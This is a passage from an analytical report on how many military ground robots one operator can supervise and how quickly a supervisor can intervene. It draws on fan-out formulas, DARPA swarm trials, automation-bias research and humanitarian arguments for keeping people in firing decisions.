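SAHRTA's developers tried to prevent this by requiring three estimates in a row. The gap between 0.70 and 0.85 also stops a small change in predicted performance from switching the help on and straight off again. But three estimates take at least ten seconds, a third of the time between warning and impact in the earlier example of an FPV attack. A crew could avoid much of this delay by using events as triggers. For example, a drone warning could immediately silence routine messages until the operator turned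 them back on.

Changes in automation can also surprise the operator. If he pushes the stick and the robot doesn't respond because software has taken over the steering, he may think the link has failed. In the experiment by Parasuraman and his co-authors, a spoken and written message announced the automation. For steering, the software should also hand back control only after the operator confirms he is ready, preferably with the robot stopped behind cover.

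People can also perform worse when they have too little to do. Without SAHRTA, they reset 69 per cent of alarms in time during underload, when there was just one alarm a minute, compared with 79 per cent under normal load. SAHRTA responded to underload by giving them back the job of tracking the circle, but their estimated workload barely rose, and the system had no other useful work to give them. On a quiet waypoint run, a crew could have the operator mark new craters, check the next leg of the route or drive a short stretch by hand.

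Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) found in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* that navigation was the main limit on performance and therefore the best task to automate. Most ground robots in combat can't yet take over navigation from a driver, so adaptive automation could at most help their crews by sorting messages, watching the battery and pointing the camera.

### Weight, batteries and fatigue

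An operator on foot also has to carry his equipment on top of his weapon, ammunition and armour. If a control unit and radio together use 25 watts, a 12-hour mission takes 300 watt-hours, or about 2 kilograms of batteries at 150 watt-hours per kilogram. If cold weather cuts their capacity by 30 per cent, he needs nearly 3 kilograms, plus spares. Battery weight hardly matters for a crew in a cellar with a generator, but someone still has to bring in the fuel.

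A tall antenna mast gives a better signal, but a soldier has to put it up in the open and take it down before the crew can move. If researchers ask only the driver to rate physical demand, they won't count this soldier's work.

Physical and mental burdens also interact. In *Characterizing cognitive workload during simulated surface extravehicular activity with integrated virtual reality*, 14 people walked on a treadmill during simulated spacewalks. When identifying rock samples became harder, they reported more workload and did worse on important parts of the mission. In *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload* (2025), people counted while walking with or without a powered leg suit. The suit significantly affected their workload ratings when they only walked, but not when they also counted. A soldier concentrating on a robot's video may likewise fail to report that his equipment is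 wearing him out.

Fatigue reduces the capacity that these tasks share. If it cuts the driver's capacity by a quarter, steering on the dry track takes 80 per cent of what remains instead of 60. The radio question takes another 27 per cent, so he is now overloaded on the dry track too. *From Canada to Japan* (2025), an experiment in long-distance robot teleoperation, found that mental demand rose by about 15 per cent in the second session, and suggests that longer use would probably tire people.

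A crew can share the driving. On a 12-hour mission, three drivers working two-hour shifts would each drive for four hours. They would also hand over control five times, and each new driver would need to know where the robot was, what was damaged and where the crew had last seen drones.

### From desks to combat

Results from desk-based tests probably carry over to combat best when they concern basic limits of attention. *Examining cognition in action* tested soldiers on laboratory attention tasks and then on combat drills in augmented reality. One of its two studies included 232 soldiers from 30 squads. The laboratory scores predicted performance in the drills. A desk test can therefore help identify soldiers who cope well with competing demands, but this doesn't show that an interface that reduces workload by ten points at a desk will do the same under fire.

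The size of a benefit depends on what else the operator has to do. SAHRTA's participants had slept nearly seven hours on average and rated their fatigue at 3.3 out of 9. They worked for less than an hour, and a missed alarm harmed nobody. The Bizon crew's evacuation took 12 hours, with a wounded man's life at stake. I trust the laboratory finding that people miss events when overloaded, and I expect the problem to be worse in combat. I am much more doubtful about automation that relies on inferring what the operator is doing. SAHRTA inferred this from the last control a participant had touched. That method is of little use when a soldier has put down the controller to pick up his rifle.

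Researchers can make tests more realistic while keeping some control over conditions. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment* (Remigereau, Darses and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of an infantry squad leader's tasks, built because field conditions are hard to control. In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance* (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 32 Dutch special-operations and support personnel cleared rooms in virtual reality, where they could walk, shoot and talk to opponents. Experts scored their awareness of threats, and the researchers counted mistaken decisions to shoot or hold fire. Adding a robot to either test would show how much awareness of his surroundings a soldier loses while supervising it.

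Field evidence about ground robots is more limited. In 2024, US cavalry soldiers in two control vehicles teleoperated four combat vehicles on reconnaissance and security missions, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported that this arrangement proved inadequate. None of the workload studies from 2025 and 2026 described here measured soldiers supervising ground robots in the field. Ukraine's monthly mission figures don't cover missed radio calls or driver exhaustion.

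Ukrainian crews could collect some of this information cheaply by having the control unit record how long drivers take to answer alerts and asking drivers to rate their workload and fatigue from one to ten at each handover. Comparing those records with collisions, wrong turns and lost robots would show which warning signs predict these problems, provided that commanders didn't use the ratings to punish drivers who admitted they were tired.

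## How many robots can one person supervise?

A commander may want to give a second robot to an operator who has attention to spare. Whether the operator can manage both depends on how long each robot can run unattended and how much time each intervention takes. Researchers call the number of robots one operator can keep working effectively the operator's fan-out.

### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it to restore its performance. Suppose a robot follows waypoints for 60 seconds before it needs its operator, who then takes 15 seconds to check its position and give it the next point. While it runs, he can spend 15 seconds on each of four other robots. When he finishes with the fourth, the first needs him again, so he can handle those four plus the first:

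fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy and also measured how much of the user's attention the robot demands. If each robot needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75, it takes 20 per cent of the operator's time, so five robots take all of it.

Interaction time is hard to measure directly because people spend much of it thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many robots people could operate, then used the formula to calculate interaction effort.

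With teleoperation, neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is one. A sharper screen or faster link helps the driver steer but doesn't let them drive two robots at once.

The waypoint operator in the earlier example spent about two minutes and 20 seconds of attention on each ten-minute kilometre, so he could in theory run four such robots. But suppose each robot gets stuck once every two kilometres and then needs 15 minutes of his attention. Two kilometres now take 35 minutes, and each robot needs his attention for nearly 20 of them, so he can't quite manage two robots.

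### Robots that have to wait

Robots often sit idle because the operator hasn't got to them yet. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added this waiting time to the calculation. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, summarise the three kinds of wait. A vehicle waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, which the basic formula already counts as interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with other vehicles, or because he hasn't yet grasped that its situation has changed.

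If the last two waits add 15 seconds, the example becomes:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 15 s | 0 s | 5 |
| 60 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| 60 s | 15 s | 45 s | 2 |
| 300 s | 15 s | 15 s | 11 |

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect in a simulation of identical aerial drones that worked independently. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, which would reduce a prediction of 12 to four. Most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness, when the operator was slow to notice that a drone needed attention. These delays cut the prediction by 36 per cent even when the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions.

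### Where the formula breaks down

The basic formula assumes that robots need help one at a time. If five robots each need the operator a fifth of the time, at unrelated moments, two or more will need the operator at once about 26 per cent of the time, and the resulting queues increase that share.

In battle, robots often need attention at the same time because of a shared cause. A jammer, for example, can stop all five of an operator's robots at once. If the operator needs 15 seconds to work out what has happened to each robot and another 15 to deal with it, the fifth robot waits two minutes before he looks at it. An average neglect time measured on quiet days is little help in predicting such delays.

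Robots with different tasks also need different amounts of attention. Three supply robots on a familiar track might each take 10 per cent of the operator's time, and a robot carrying a casualty might take 60 per cent. Together they take 90 per cent, so he can just about handle all four. He could not handle two robots carrying casualties, even with no supply robots. Switching between tasks also takes time, since he has to remember what each robot was doing and what counts as trouble for it.

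The longer an operator neglects a robot, the more he has to catch up on. After a minute, a glance may be enough. After ten minutes, there may be new craters on the track and the infantry may have moved. If better software doubled the neglect time in the example to 120 seconds, but the waiting time also doubled, to 30 seconds, fan-out would rise only from 3 to about 3.7.

Neglect time is ambiguous. A robot might be able to drive alone for five minutes, but a nervous operator might check it every 20 seconds. The doctoral dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) argues that existing fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables mix the robot's capability with the person's behaviour. It therefore splits neglect time into two parts, one of which measures only what the robot can do.

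The number of robots can also change during a mission, as some break down and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of flocks of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

Compared with when the flock stayed the same size between clips, people tended to rate their workload the same or higher after it shrank slightly, and the same or lower after it grew slightly. With changes of eight or more drones, these differences disappeared, but people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that bigger changes would affect workload more, and they attribute the opposite result to a mental reset. That explanation still needs testing, especially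 since they compared averages without reporting significance tests. Spotting a missing drone is only a small part of supervision. Still, a commander who takes one robot away from an overloaded operator shouldn't count on immediate relief.

Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define a maximum swarm size that one person can manage, because it varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour.

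### Giving orders to a group

An operator can handle more robots if he gives each order to a whole group. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the robotics researcher Julie Adams compares such orders to plays in American football. The commander picks a prepared play, adjusts it to the situation and sends it to many robots at once. His workload rises while he prepares the play and drops once he has issued it.

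Suppose an operator has 100 robots in ten groups, and each group needs a new play every five minutes. If a play takes 20 seconds to prepare, the ten plays take 200 of every 300 seconds. That leaves him 20 minutes an hour for individual robots that get into trouble. If rescuing a robot takes one minute, he can keep up only if each robot needs rescuing no more than once every five hours.

Group orders therefore work best when robots can recover by themselves or are expendable. An operator might accept losing three of ten small scouts, but he can't abandon a robot carrying a wounded soldier.

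An intermediary such as RoboLeader, the planning program described in the previous two sections, shortens the interaction in a different way. The operator deals only with this program, which coordinates the robots and sends him proposals. If he can approve a route in 5 seconds instead of spending 15 planning it, fan-out in the earlier example with 15 seconds of waiting rises from 3 to 4 (60 / 20 + 1). The gain is small because he still has to understand the robot's situation. He could save more time by approving routes without checking them, but then he would miss the program's mistakes.

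The RoboLeader experiments suggest that such help frees attention but doesn't remove the limit on how many robots one person can supervise. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, people found more threats when RoboLeader kept the vehicles the right distance apart, but no more when it also proposed routes. The number of vehicles stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how many more a person could have supervised. In an earlier RoboLeader experiment by Chen's group, people found fewer targets and had worse situation awareness with eight robots than with four.

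### One supervisor underground

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested small supervisory crews in the field through two programmes. In its Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into tunnels and other underground spaces to locate objects such as mobile phones. Only one person per team could interact directly with the robots, and the surroundings severely limited radio communication.

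*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush et al., 2021) describes the system that one team, MARBLE, built for its wheeled, tracked and flying robots. The robots chose where to explore, planned their own routes and kept going outside radio range. The supervisor could give a few high-level commands, such as emergency stop, go to this point, return home and drop a radio beacon. A map on the supervisor's screen showed each robot's position, goal and planned path.

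MARBLE also automated small decisions that would have interrupted the supervisor. The ground robots could drop relay beacons by themselves, for example at a junction, after a set distance or when they lost contact. The beacons stored data and passed it on when another robot came within range. When several robots found the same object, software merged their reports. The supervisor then checked the picture and location and made any corrections before submitting the report.

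The map display also needed changes. In a typical hour, one robot built a map of about two megabytes. Sending the whole map every ten seconds would have used about 360 megabytes over that hour, an average of 0.8 megabits per second for each robot. MARBLE's robots instead sent only the new pieces, and the base station assembled them for the supervisor. The robots could also request pieces they had missed, so a gap in the link only delayed the map.

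These changes made neglect time long and interactions short. The supervisor often worked from old information as a result, which was acceptable because the objects did not move. Ohradzansky and colleagues note that other teams relied heavily on the supervisor to coordinate their robots, so limiting each team to one supervisor did not guarantee much autonomy. A team could lose points by leaving a robot unattended, but nobody was hunting the robot and it carried no passenger.

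### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA's other programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), aimed at much larger groups. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on the programme's final exercise at a US Army urban training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their team had built a swarm of small, cheap aerial drones and wheeled robots.

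The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. He started parts of a plan the team had prepared, then gave further orders, such as to survey a building. Software could choose suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. He did not drive them. Live video had been of little use outdoors in earlier exercises. The robots looked for printed tags that stood for enemies, civilians and intelligence. Simple software could read these tags, which spared the commander most of the work of identifying blurred shapes.

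To measure workload, Adams and colleagues had the commander wear a chest sensor and a microphone, and placed a noise meter on the table. Every five seconds, software estimated his workload on a scale where 60 or more meant overload. The software used the neural networks developed for SAHRTA, the adaptive system described in the previous section. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked him to rate his workload, stress and fatigue.

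Two commanders took turns. Across 12 shifts, four of them indoors with only simulated robots, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The longest unbroken spell in that range lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The table shows the eight outdoor shifts, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Real ground robots | Real aerial drones | Simulated robots | Estimates in overload |
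|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | Second | 10 | 44 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th | First | 8 | 66 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th | First | 8 | 78 | 80 to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16th | Second | 10 | 81 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, midday | Second | 10 | 71 (108 planned) | Up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17th, afternoon | First | 8 | 23 | None | 0% |
| 18th, morning | Second | 10 | 17 | None | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon | Both | 30 | 110 | 50 | 0% (first commander only) |

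Overload depended on more than the number of robots. The second commander was overloaded more often with 27 robots than the first was with over 80, so differences between people or missions mattered at least as much. In the first 35 minutes of the second commander's worst shift, on the 16th, important visitors were watching and 16.2 per cent of his estimates showed overload. That fell to 4.7 per cent after most of the visitors had left, although the team had added 30 simulated robots.

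When many robots took off together, they blocked one another's paths. A commander normally gave them time to sort this out by themselves, but with the visitors watching, this commander also started sending new orders early to get the swarm moving. Leaving robots alone for a while is sometimes better, because each new order adds work and may interrupt a recovery already under way.

The longest overload came on the 17th while the mobile network was failing. The team was restarting its systems with 30 simulated robots, and the commander was trying to issue orders that did not go through. On another occasion, the first commander had to give orders using robot positions that were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," he recalled. He also felt overloaded when he could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick them one by one. Some of the robots were real and some simulated,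 and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area.

The workload figures have a serious gap because nobody measured visual workload, which was much of the commander's work. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average value from a model of a different task. That estimate could easily have missed a commander who was visually overloaded. The noise meter also failed in every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The commanders rated their own workload at only 33 out of 100 on average, but they had helped to build the system and used it for hours every week.

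The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On the 16th, the commander deployed 103 different robots during the shift, but the team had only 91 real ones, so at least 12 were simulated. When one person was in command outdoors, the real swarm never included more than ten ground robots. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can direct about 90 small robots with high autonomy, most of them flying. It is much weaker evidence that one person can direct 90 ground robots, which have to cope with mud, ditches and fallen trees.

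*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes RISE, another OFFSET system. Its developers used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 autonomous vehicles.

Although one commander supervised the swarm, other team members kept it running. They changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, looked after the network and walked among disabled drones with a device that returned them to the game. An experimenter also relayed messages to the commander.

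### Several people for one robot

Military crews, by contrast, have had more operators than robots. In its Robotic Combat Vehicle experiments, the US Army typically assigned two soldiers in a separate control vehicle to each teleoperated vehicle, one to drive the robot and one to operate its sensors and weapon. The fan-out was therefore half a robot per operator, not counting the people who drove and commanded the control vehicle. In the 2024 exercise described in the previous section, even two control vehicles for four robots proved inadequate. In 2025, the Army cancelled its plan to buy the robotic vehicles.

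A Ukrainian supply run can also take several people. Someone drives the robot, and a navigator may follow the route and talk to the infantry. A drone pilot provides the view from above, and a mechanic prepares the robot and repairs it afterwards. One person may do two of these jobs on an easy run, while a 12-hour mission may need several drivers.

Autonomy that helps only the driver barely changes the total. Suppose each robot needs a driver, a navigator and a drone pilot, and one mechanic looks after four robots:

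| Arrangement | People for three robots | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot has its own driver, navigator and drone pilot | 9.75 | 0.31 |
| One person supervises all three, but each keeps its own navigator and drone pilot | 7.75 | 0.39 |
| The robots share one supervisor, one navigator and one drone pilot | 3.75 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the driver's fan-out triples, but the unit needs only two fewer people. It saves many more if one navigator and one drone pilot can also serve all three robots. This is easiest when the robots travel the same road, but then a single blocked road or jammer can stop all three.

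This fits RAND's judgement that ground robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. The robots' clearest benefit is that most of those people can work away from the most exposed stretch of the route. A brigade that used robots instead of soldiers to carry supplies might need just as many people, but fewer of them would have to cross open ground with drones overhead.

### Crews that rotate while the robot stays

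A remote crew can also change shifts without sending anyone to the front. A Ukrainian unit claims that a remotely controlled machine-gun robot held a position for 45 days in 2025. If the robot's operators worked eight-hour shifts, that would have taken 135 shifts. If infantry had held the position, soldiers would have had to travel there and back for every relief.

The robot would still have needed plenty of people. Filling one operator's seat around the clock takes at least three people a day. Drones also watched the area, and if one pilot was on duty at all times, that adds three more. According to the claim, the crew serviced and reloaded the robot every 48 hours, or about 22 times in 45 days. If they had to pull it back each time, another robot or some soldiers would have had to take its place.

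A stationary gun can be left unattended for longer than a moving supply robot, because it can't drive into a ditch. If software reliably flagged movement, one person might watch several guns on a quiet night. But if an enemy attacked all the positions at once, the guns would all need attention together, which the formula doesn't account for. If a person has to aim and decide whether to fire at each position, a unit should have enough operators for such an attack, even if some have little to do the rest of the time.

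### Sharing robots and information

Adding operators creates extra work because each knows only part of the situation and must keep the others informed. The drone pilot may have seen an FPV drone while the driver is studying a rut. The navigator may know that the infantry has moved while the robot is still heading for the old position. In the earlier example of an FPV attack, a ten-second delay in passing on the warning took up a third of the time before impact.

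In OFFSET's last shift, two commanders shared the robots by splitting the town into east and west, and each gave orders to those in his own half. The first said this lowered his workload because he trusted his partner to look after the other side. The second felt that his workload had risen because he had to put up with more talk in the room, warn his partner about possible conflicts and work out whose order had caused something near the boundary. The team measured only the first commander that day, so the zero in the table does not include the second.

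*Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) compared ways for operators to keep each other informed. Eighteen students worked in pairs, using tablets to make nine small robots move objects indoors. Once someone had set an object's destination, the robots could arrange themselves and push it without further help. Each pair worked under four conditions: no communication, talking and gesturing, information on their screens, and both kinds of communication together.

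The students rated talking with a shared display best for the amount and quality of information and for understanding what their partner was doing. They rated talking without the display slightly higher for understanding what their partner intended. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. A crew could similarly show positions, routes and current orders on a shared map, and use the radio to explain why someone is about to change them.

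A shared display doesn't settle who controls a robot. When both students tried to move the same robot, it followed the most recent command. On a supply run, a navigator's waypoint could therefore override a driver who was steering round a mine. Patel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which operators did better when each had assigned robots than when they shared a pool and risked giving the same robot conflicting goals.

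A ground-robot crew could let one person steer at a time and show his name next to the robot on everyone's screen. To hand over, he would tell the next driver about any damage, the next obstacle and where drones had last appeared, and keep control until the next driver confirmed he was taking over. Anyone in the crew should still be able to order an emergency stop, since the drone pilot may see the danger before the driver does.

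## Can an operator step in before it is too late?

An emergency stop helps only if someone orders it in time. A teleoperator who sees danger on his video can let go of the stick within a second or two. A supervisor may be looking at another robot or at the tree line when an alert comes, so he has to work out what is happening before he can act.

### Thirteen and a half seconds

Suppose a supply robot is following waypoints by itself and comes to a road. Its software alerts the operator that it will cross in 10 seconds unless he stops it. He has just heard that a drone is watching the road, so he would want to stop it. With invented but plausible times, his intervention goes like this:

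| Step | What happens | Time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The alert crosses the link and appears on the control unit | 1 s | 1 s |
| Noticing | The operator turns from what he was doing | 3 s | 4 s |
| Understanding | He finds the robot on the map, opens its camera view and works out what it is about to do | 7 s | 11 s |
| Deciding | He weighs stopping against letting it cross | 2 s | 13 s |
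| Command | He presses stop, and the signal reaches the robot | 0.5 s | 13.5 s |

time to spare = time until the robot acts − time to intervene = 10 − 13.5 = −3.5 seconds

At 10 km/h, the robot is nearly 10 metres past the edge of the road when the operator's stop command arrives. Depending on the road's width, it stops either on the far side or in the middle, where a drone can hit it most easily.

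A perfect radio link would save at most 1.5 seconds, so the command would still come two seconds late. The operator spends over half of his time understanding the situation. If the control unit opened the right camera view automatically and marked the road, he might do this in three seconds instead of seven. The command would then arrive after 9.5 seconds, when the robot is 1.4 metres from the road. It needs 1.3 metres to brake, so it would stop about 10 centimetres short of the road.

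That is too close to rely on, because response times vary. An operator who averages 9.5 seconds will often take 11 or 12. Designers should plan for a slow response, such as the time within which operators complete 95% of interventions. If that is 20 seconds, the robot has to send its alert at least 56 metres before the road, plus its braking distance. It can do this for a road on its map, but not for a fallen tree that its camera first detects 15 metres ahead.

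The software also can't treat silence during the 10-second warning as the operator's consent for the robot to cross. An operator who approves may say nothing, but so may one who hasn't yet had time to object, is taking cover, or never received the alert.

A longer warning solves only part of this problem. The control unit would also have to confirm that the alert appeared and that someone was there to read it, for example by having the operator tap "seen" before the countdown starts. Without that tap, the robot would stop before reaching the road, preferably under trees.

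### Why watching makes people slow

After an alert, a supervisor has to work out which way the camera points, how the robot handles and what it passed a minute ago, all of which a driver would already know. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, call this an out-of-the-loop control problem, in which a person can't regain enough awareness to react properly in time. They wrote the report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

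The report blames this problem for two friendly-fire incidents involving US Patriot air-defence systems in Iraq in 2003. One of the first things the commander in charge asked was how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

More reliable automation can make operators even slower to take over. Puscas (2022) calls this the "automation conundrum" in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The more reliable the automation, the less likely its operator is to notice critical information and be able to take over.

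Suppose a robot makes ten road crossings a night. If it needs help at one crossing in five, its operator will learn to watch every crossing. If it needs help at one in 500, he will wait 50 nights on average for the first problem. By then he will probably have stopped watching closely and may be out of practice at driving by hand. The more reliable robot will still have far fewer accidents unless he almost never catches its mistakes, but a commander shouldn't count on him as a second safeguard.

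People can't keep their attention on a system that rarely needs them, so telling operators to concentrate harder is unlikely to help. Puscas relays suggestions that operators be asked to search for specific objects or anomalies, or be prompted to check the system's status. Drawing on an interview with Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situation awareness, she concludes that operators need meaningful tasks. On a supply run, the operator could choose exactly where to cross each road. He would then already know the crossing when the alert came, which would shorten the seven seconds he needs to understand it.

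### Why people approve bad advice

An operator can meet the 10-second deadline by skipping the understanding step, because the other four steps take only 6.5 seconds. A deadline too short for a proper check therefore encourages him to press a button without one, and if the software is usually right, this will usually do no harm.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine and assume that its information is correct. According to Boulanin and colleagues, operators who think a system is reliable turn their attention elsewhere and monitor it less well. The risk is especially high when they are doing several tasks or controlling several systems.

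Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. An operator who checks all of them and spots 80% of the errors lets two through. If he only has time to check a quarter of them and approves the rest, he catches two errors on average and lets eight through. More than nine in ten of his approvals are still right, so he has little reason, judging by his record, to change how he works.

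The opposite mistake is to ignore a system that is right, and it can be hard to tell which mistake a crew made. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, for a fighter jet and shot it down. Puscas attributes this to a confusing display and too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system, while Boulanin and colleagues cite it as an example of too little trust. These explanations could both be right if the crew believed one piece of information from the system and disregarded another. An interface therefore has to help the operator judge each piece of information separately, for example by showing high confidence in a vehicle's position but low confidence in its type.

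### What experiments measured

The closest measurements for ground robots come from the Fort Benning experiment, in which a simulated robot asked soldiers for help. The soldiers took about four or five seconds on average to answer. The road example may therefore seem too pessimistic, since it allows 12 seconds for the operator to notice, understand and decide. If the operator answered in five seconds and the link delays were the same, the stop command would arrive after 6.5 seconds.

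But 28 to 55 per cent of the answers were wrong, depending on the display, even though the simulation paused for each request. The soldiers could also answer quickly because they expected frequent requests and each one highlighted the choices. An operator who has watched an uneventful run for two hours would probably be slower, though the experiment can't show by how much.

The earlier simulations with RoboLeader and with a robot that met pedestrians measured mistakes but reveal less about timing. The first RoboLeader experiment is some evidence that an interface can reduce automation bias by showing the reason for a suggestion. The pedestrian experiment suggests that a veto can work well if the person has time to use it, and that requiring approval doesn't guarantee good judgement.

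Research on cars and aircraft is also relevant. Boulanin and colleagues note that many aviation accidents followed a sudden handover from autopilot to pilot, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Pilots and drivers sit inside their vehicles and can feel them move. Ground-robot operators have to recover their awareness from a narrow and possibly delayed picture, so they are unlikely to take over faster than pilots or drivers do. None of the experiments described here timed soldiers stopping a real ground robot in the field after a long period of monitoring.

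### Approval, veto or limits set beforehand

A crew can approve each of the robot's actions (human in the loop), veto actions (human on the loop), or set limits before the mission and let the robot act by itself within them.

| | Waits for approval | Acts unless vetoed | Acts within limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on tempo | No faster than the operator, and slower if several robots are waiting | The robot acts when the veto period ends | As fast as the software allows |
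| Demands on the interface | Show the proposed action and the evidence for it, and make refusing as easy as approving | Deliver the warning reliably, show the time left and offer a veto that works at once | Let the crew set places, times and permitted actions, and show which limits are in force |
| Failure to expect | The robot waits in the open, or the operator approves without looking | The robot acts while the operator is still working out what is happening | The situation changes after the crew has set the limits |

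A robot that needs approval to cross the road stops at the edge for at least 3.5 seconds, and much longer if the operator is busy. If the link fails, it waits indefinitely unless it has another rule to follow. With a 10-second veto, the robot will cross before the operator can object.

The crew might set limits beforehand, allowing the robot to cross only at one marked culvert, between 2 and 4 a.m., and only if its sensors detect no vehicle within 200 metres. The operator then doesn't have to hurry, because he decided in the cellar before departure. But the robot may cross in front of a drone that arrived at 1.55 a.m. if nobody thought to include drones in the limits or its sensors missed this one.

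For weapons, the limits can cover the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. These limits affect one another. Suppose a crew checks that a field is empty of civilians and then lets a gun fire there by itself for ten minutes. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second can cover 840 metres in that time, so the crew would have to know that nobody was within 840 metres of the field when the ten minutes began, or be able to keep people out. If the gun were allowed to fire for only one minute, 84 metres would be enough.

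Limits can also reduce how often the operator has to intervene. A robot might cross quiet tracks on its own within set limits, announce a main-road crossing early enough for the operator to veto it, and wait for approval before entering a village. Boulanin and colleagues likewise conclude that forces need to combine limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings and human supervision, and they warn against relying on supervision alone.

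### When the robot carries a gun

Stopping a supply robot unnecessarily usually delays it and exposes it to attack. Firing a machine gun by mistake can kill someone, so an armed UGV needs stricter human control over its weapon than over its driving. The crew could let the robot drive itself between waypoints but require a person to approve every burst of fire.

The Droid TW 12.7, the remotely operated Ukrainian machine-gun robot described earlier, has software that can flag soldiers more than 600 metres away. Such software typically compares each video frame with patterns learned from example pictures and draws a box round a shape that resembles a person or vehicle. The operator then has to zoom in, judge what the shape is and decide whether to fire.

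A box can help the operator notice someone, but it gives him little information about who the person is. If a narrow lens spreads 1,280 pixels over five degrees, a soldier 1.8 metres tall appears about 44 pixels high at 600 metres, and his hand is only two or three pixels wide. The operator might see that the soldier is walking, but not whether he is holding a grenade or a white cloth. If the software labels the box "enemy" instead of "person", the label encourages the operator to assume something the image does not show.

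At 600 metres, the operator usually has time to look properly. Someone running at 3 metres a second needs 200 seconds to cover that distance, and covers about 40 metres in the 13.5 seconds of the road example. Even a motorcycle at 54 km/h needs 40 seconds. A human in the loop is therefore practical against an approach across open ground, as long as the aid detects it early. However, a soldier who comes round a wall 30 metres away can reach the robot in 10 seconds. An operator already watching that wall through the gun's camera may be able to respond in time, but one who first has to find the robot on a map won't.

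An armed robot also gives its crew more to watch. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Under a planning rule, one robot with one gun would need three people, and three such robots would need seven. This fits the finding that one person can't effectively monitor the weapon, its surroundings and the robot at the same time. A detection aid helps with only part of that work, so it isn't a good reason to give one gunner several guns.

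A Ukrainian official quoted in Small Wars Journal gave a humanitarian reason for keeping people in firing decisions. The official said that Ukrainian forces still operate in areas where civilians live, including children and elderly people, and that letting robots decide to strike and kill there "would be a very dangerous development". This reason applies even if detection software becomes very good at finding people, because the software would also find civilians.

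The ICRC also raises the problem that wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects, may look much the same to a sensor as they did before. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking that law. The two Russian soldiers mentioned earlier, who surrendered to remotely controlled machines, survived because a person could recognise what they were doing and hold fire.

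The official's statement describes a policy, and outsiders can't easily check how crews apply it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if the operator merely rubber-stamps the software's choice of target, the weapon is effectively autonomous even though it appears to be remotely controlled. To tell whether operators are doing more than this, an army could have the control unit record how long they looked at each target, which picture they saw and how often they refused to fire.

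### What the rules ask of an interface

Puscas quotes the 2012 edition of US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. That edition requires an interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon issued a new edition in 2023, so these requirements may have changed.

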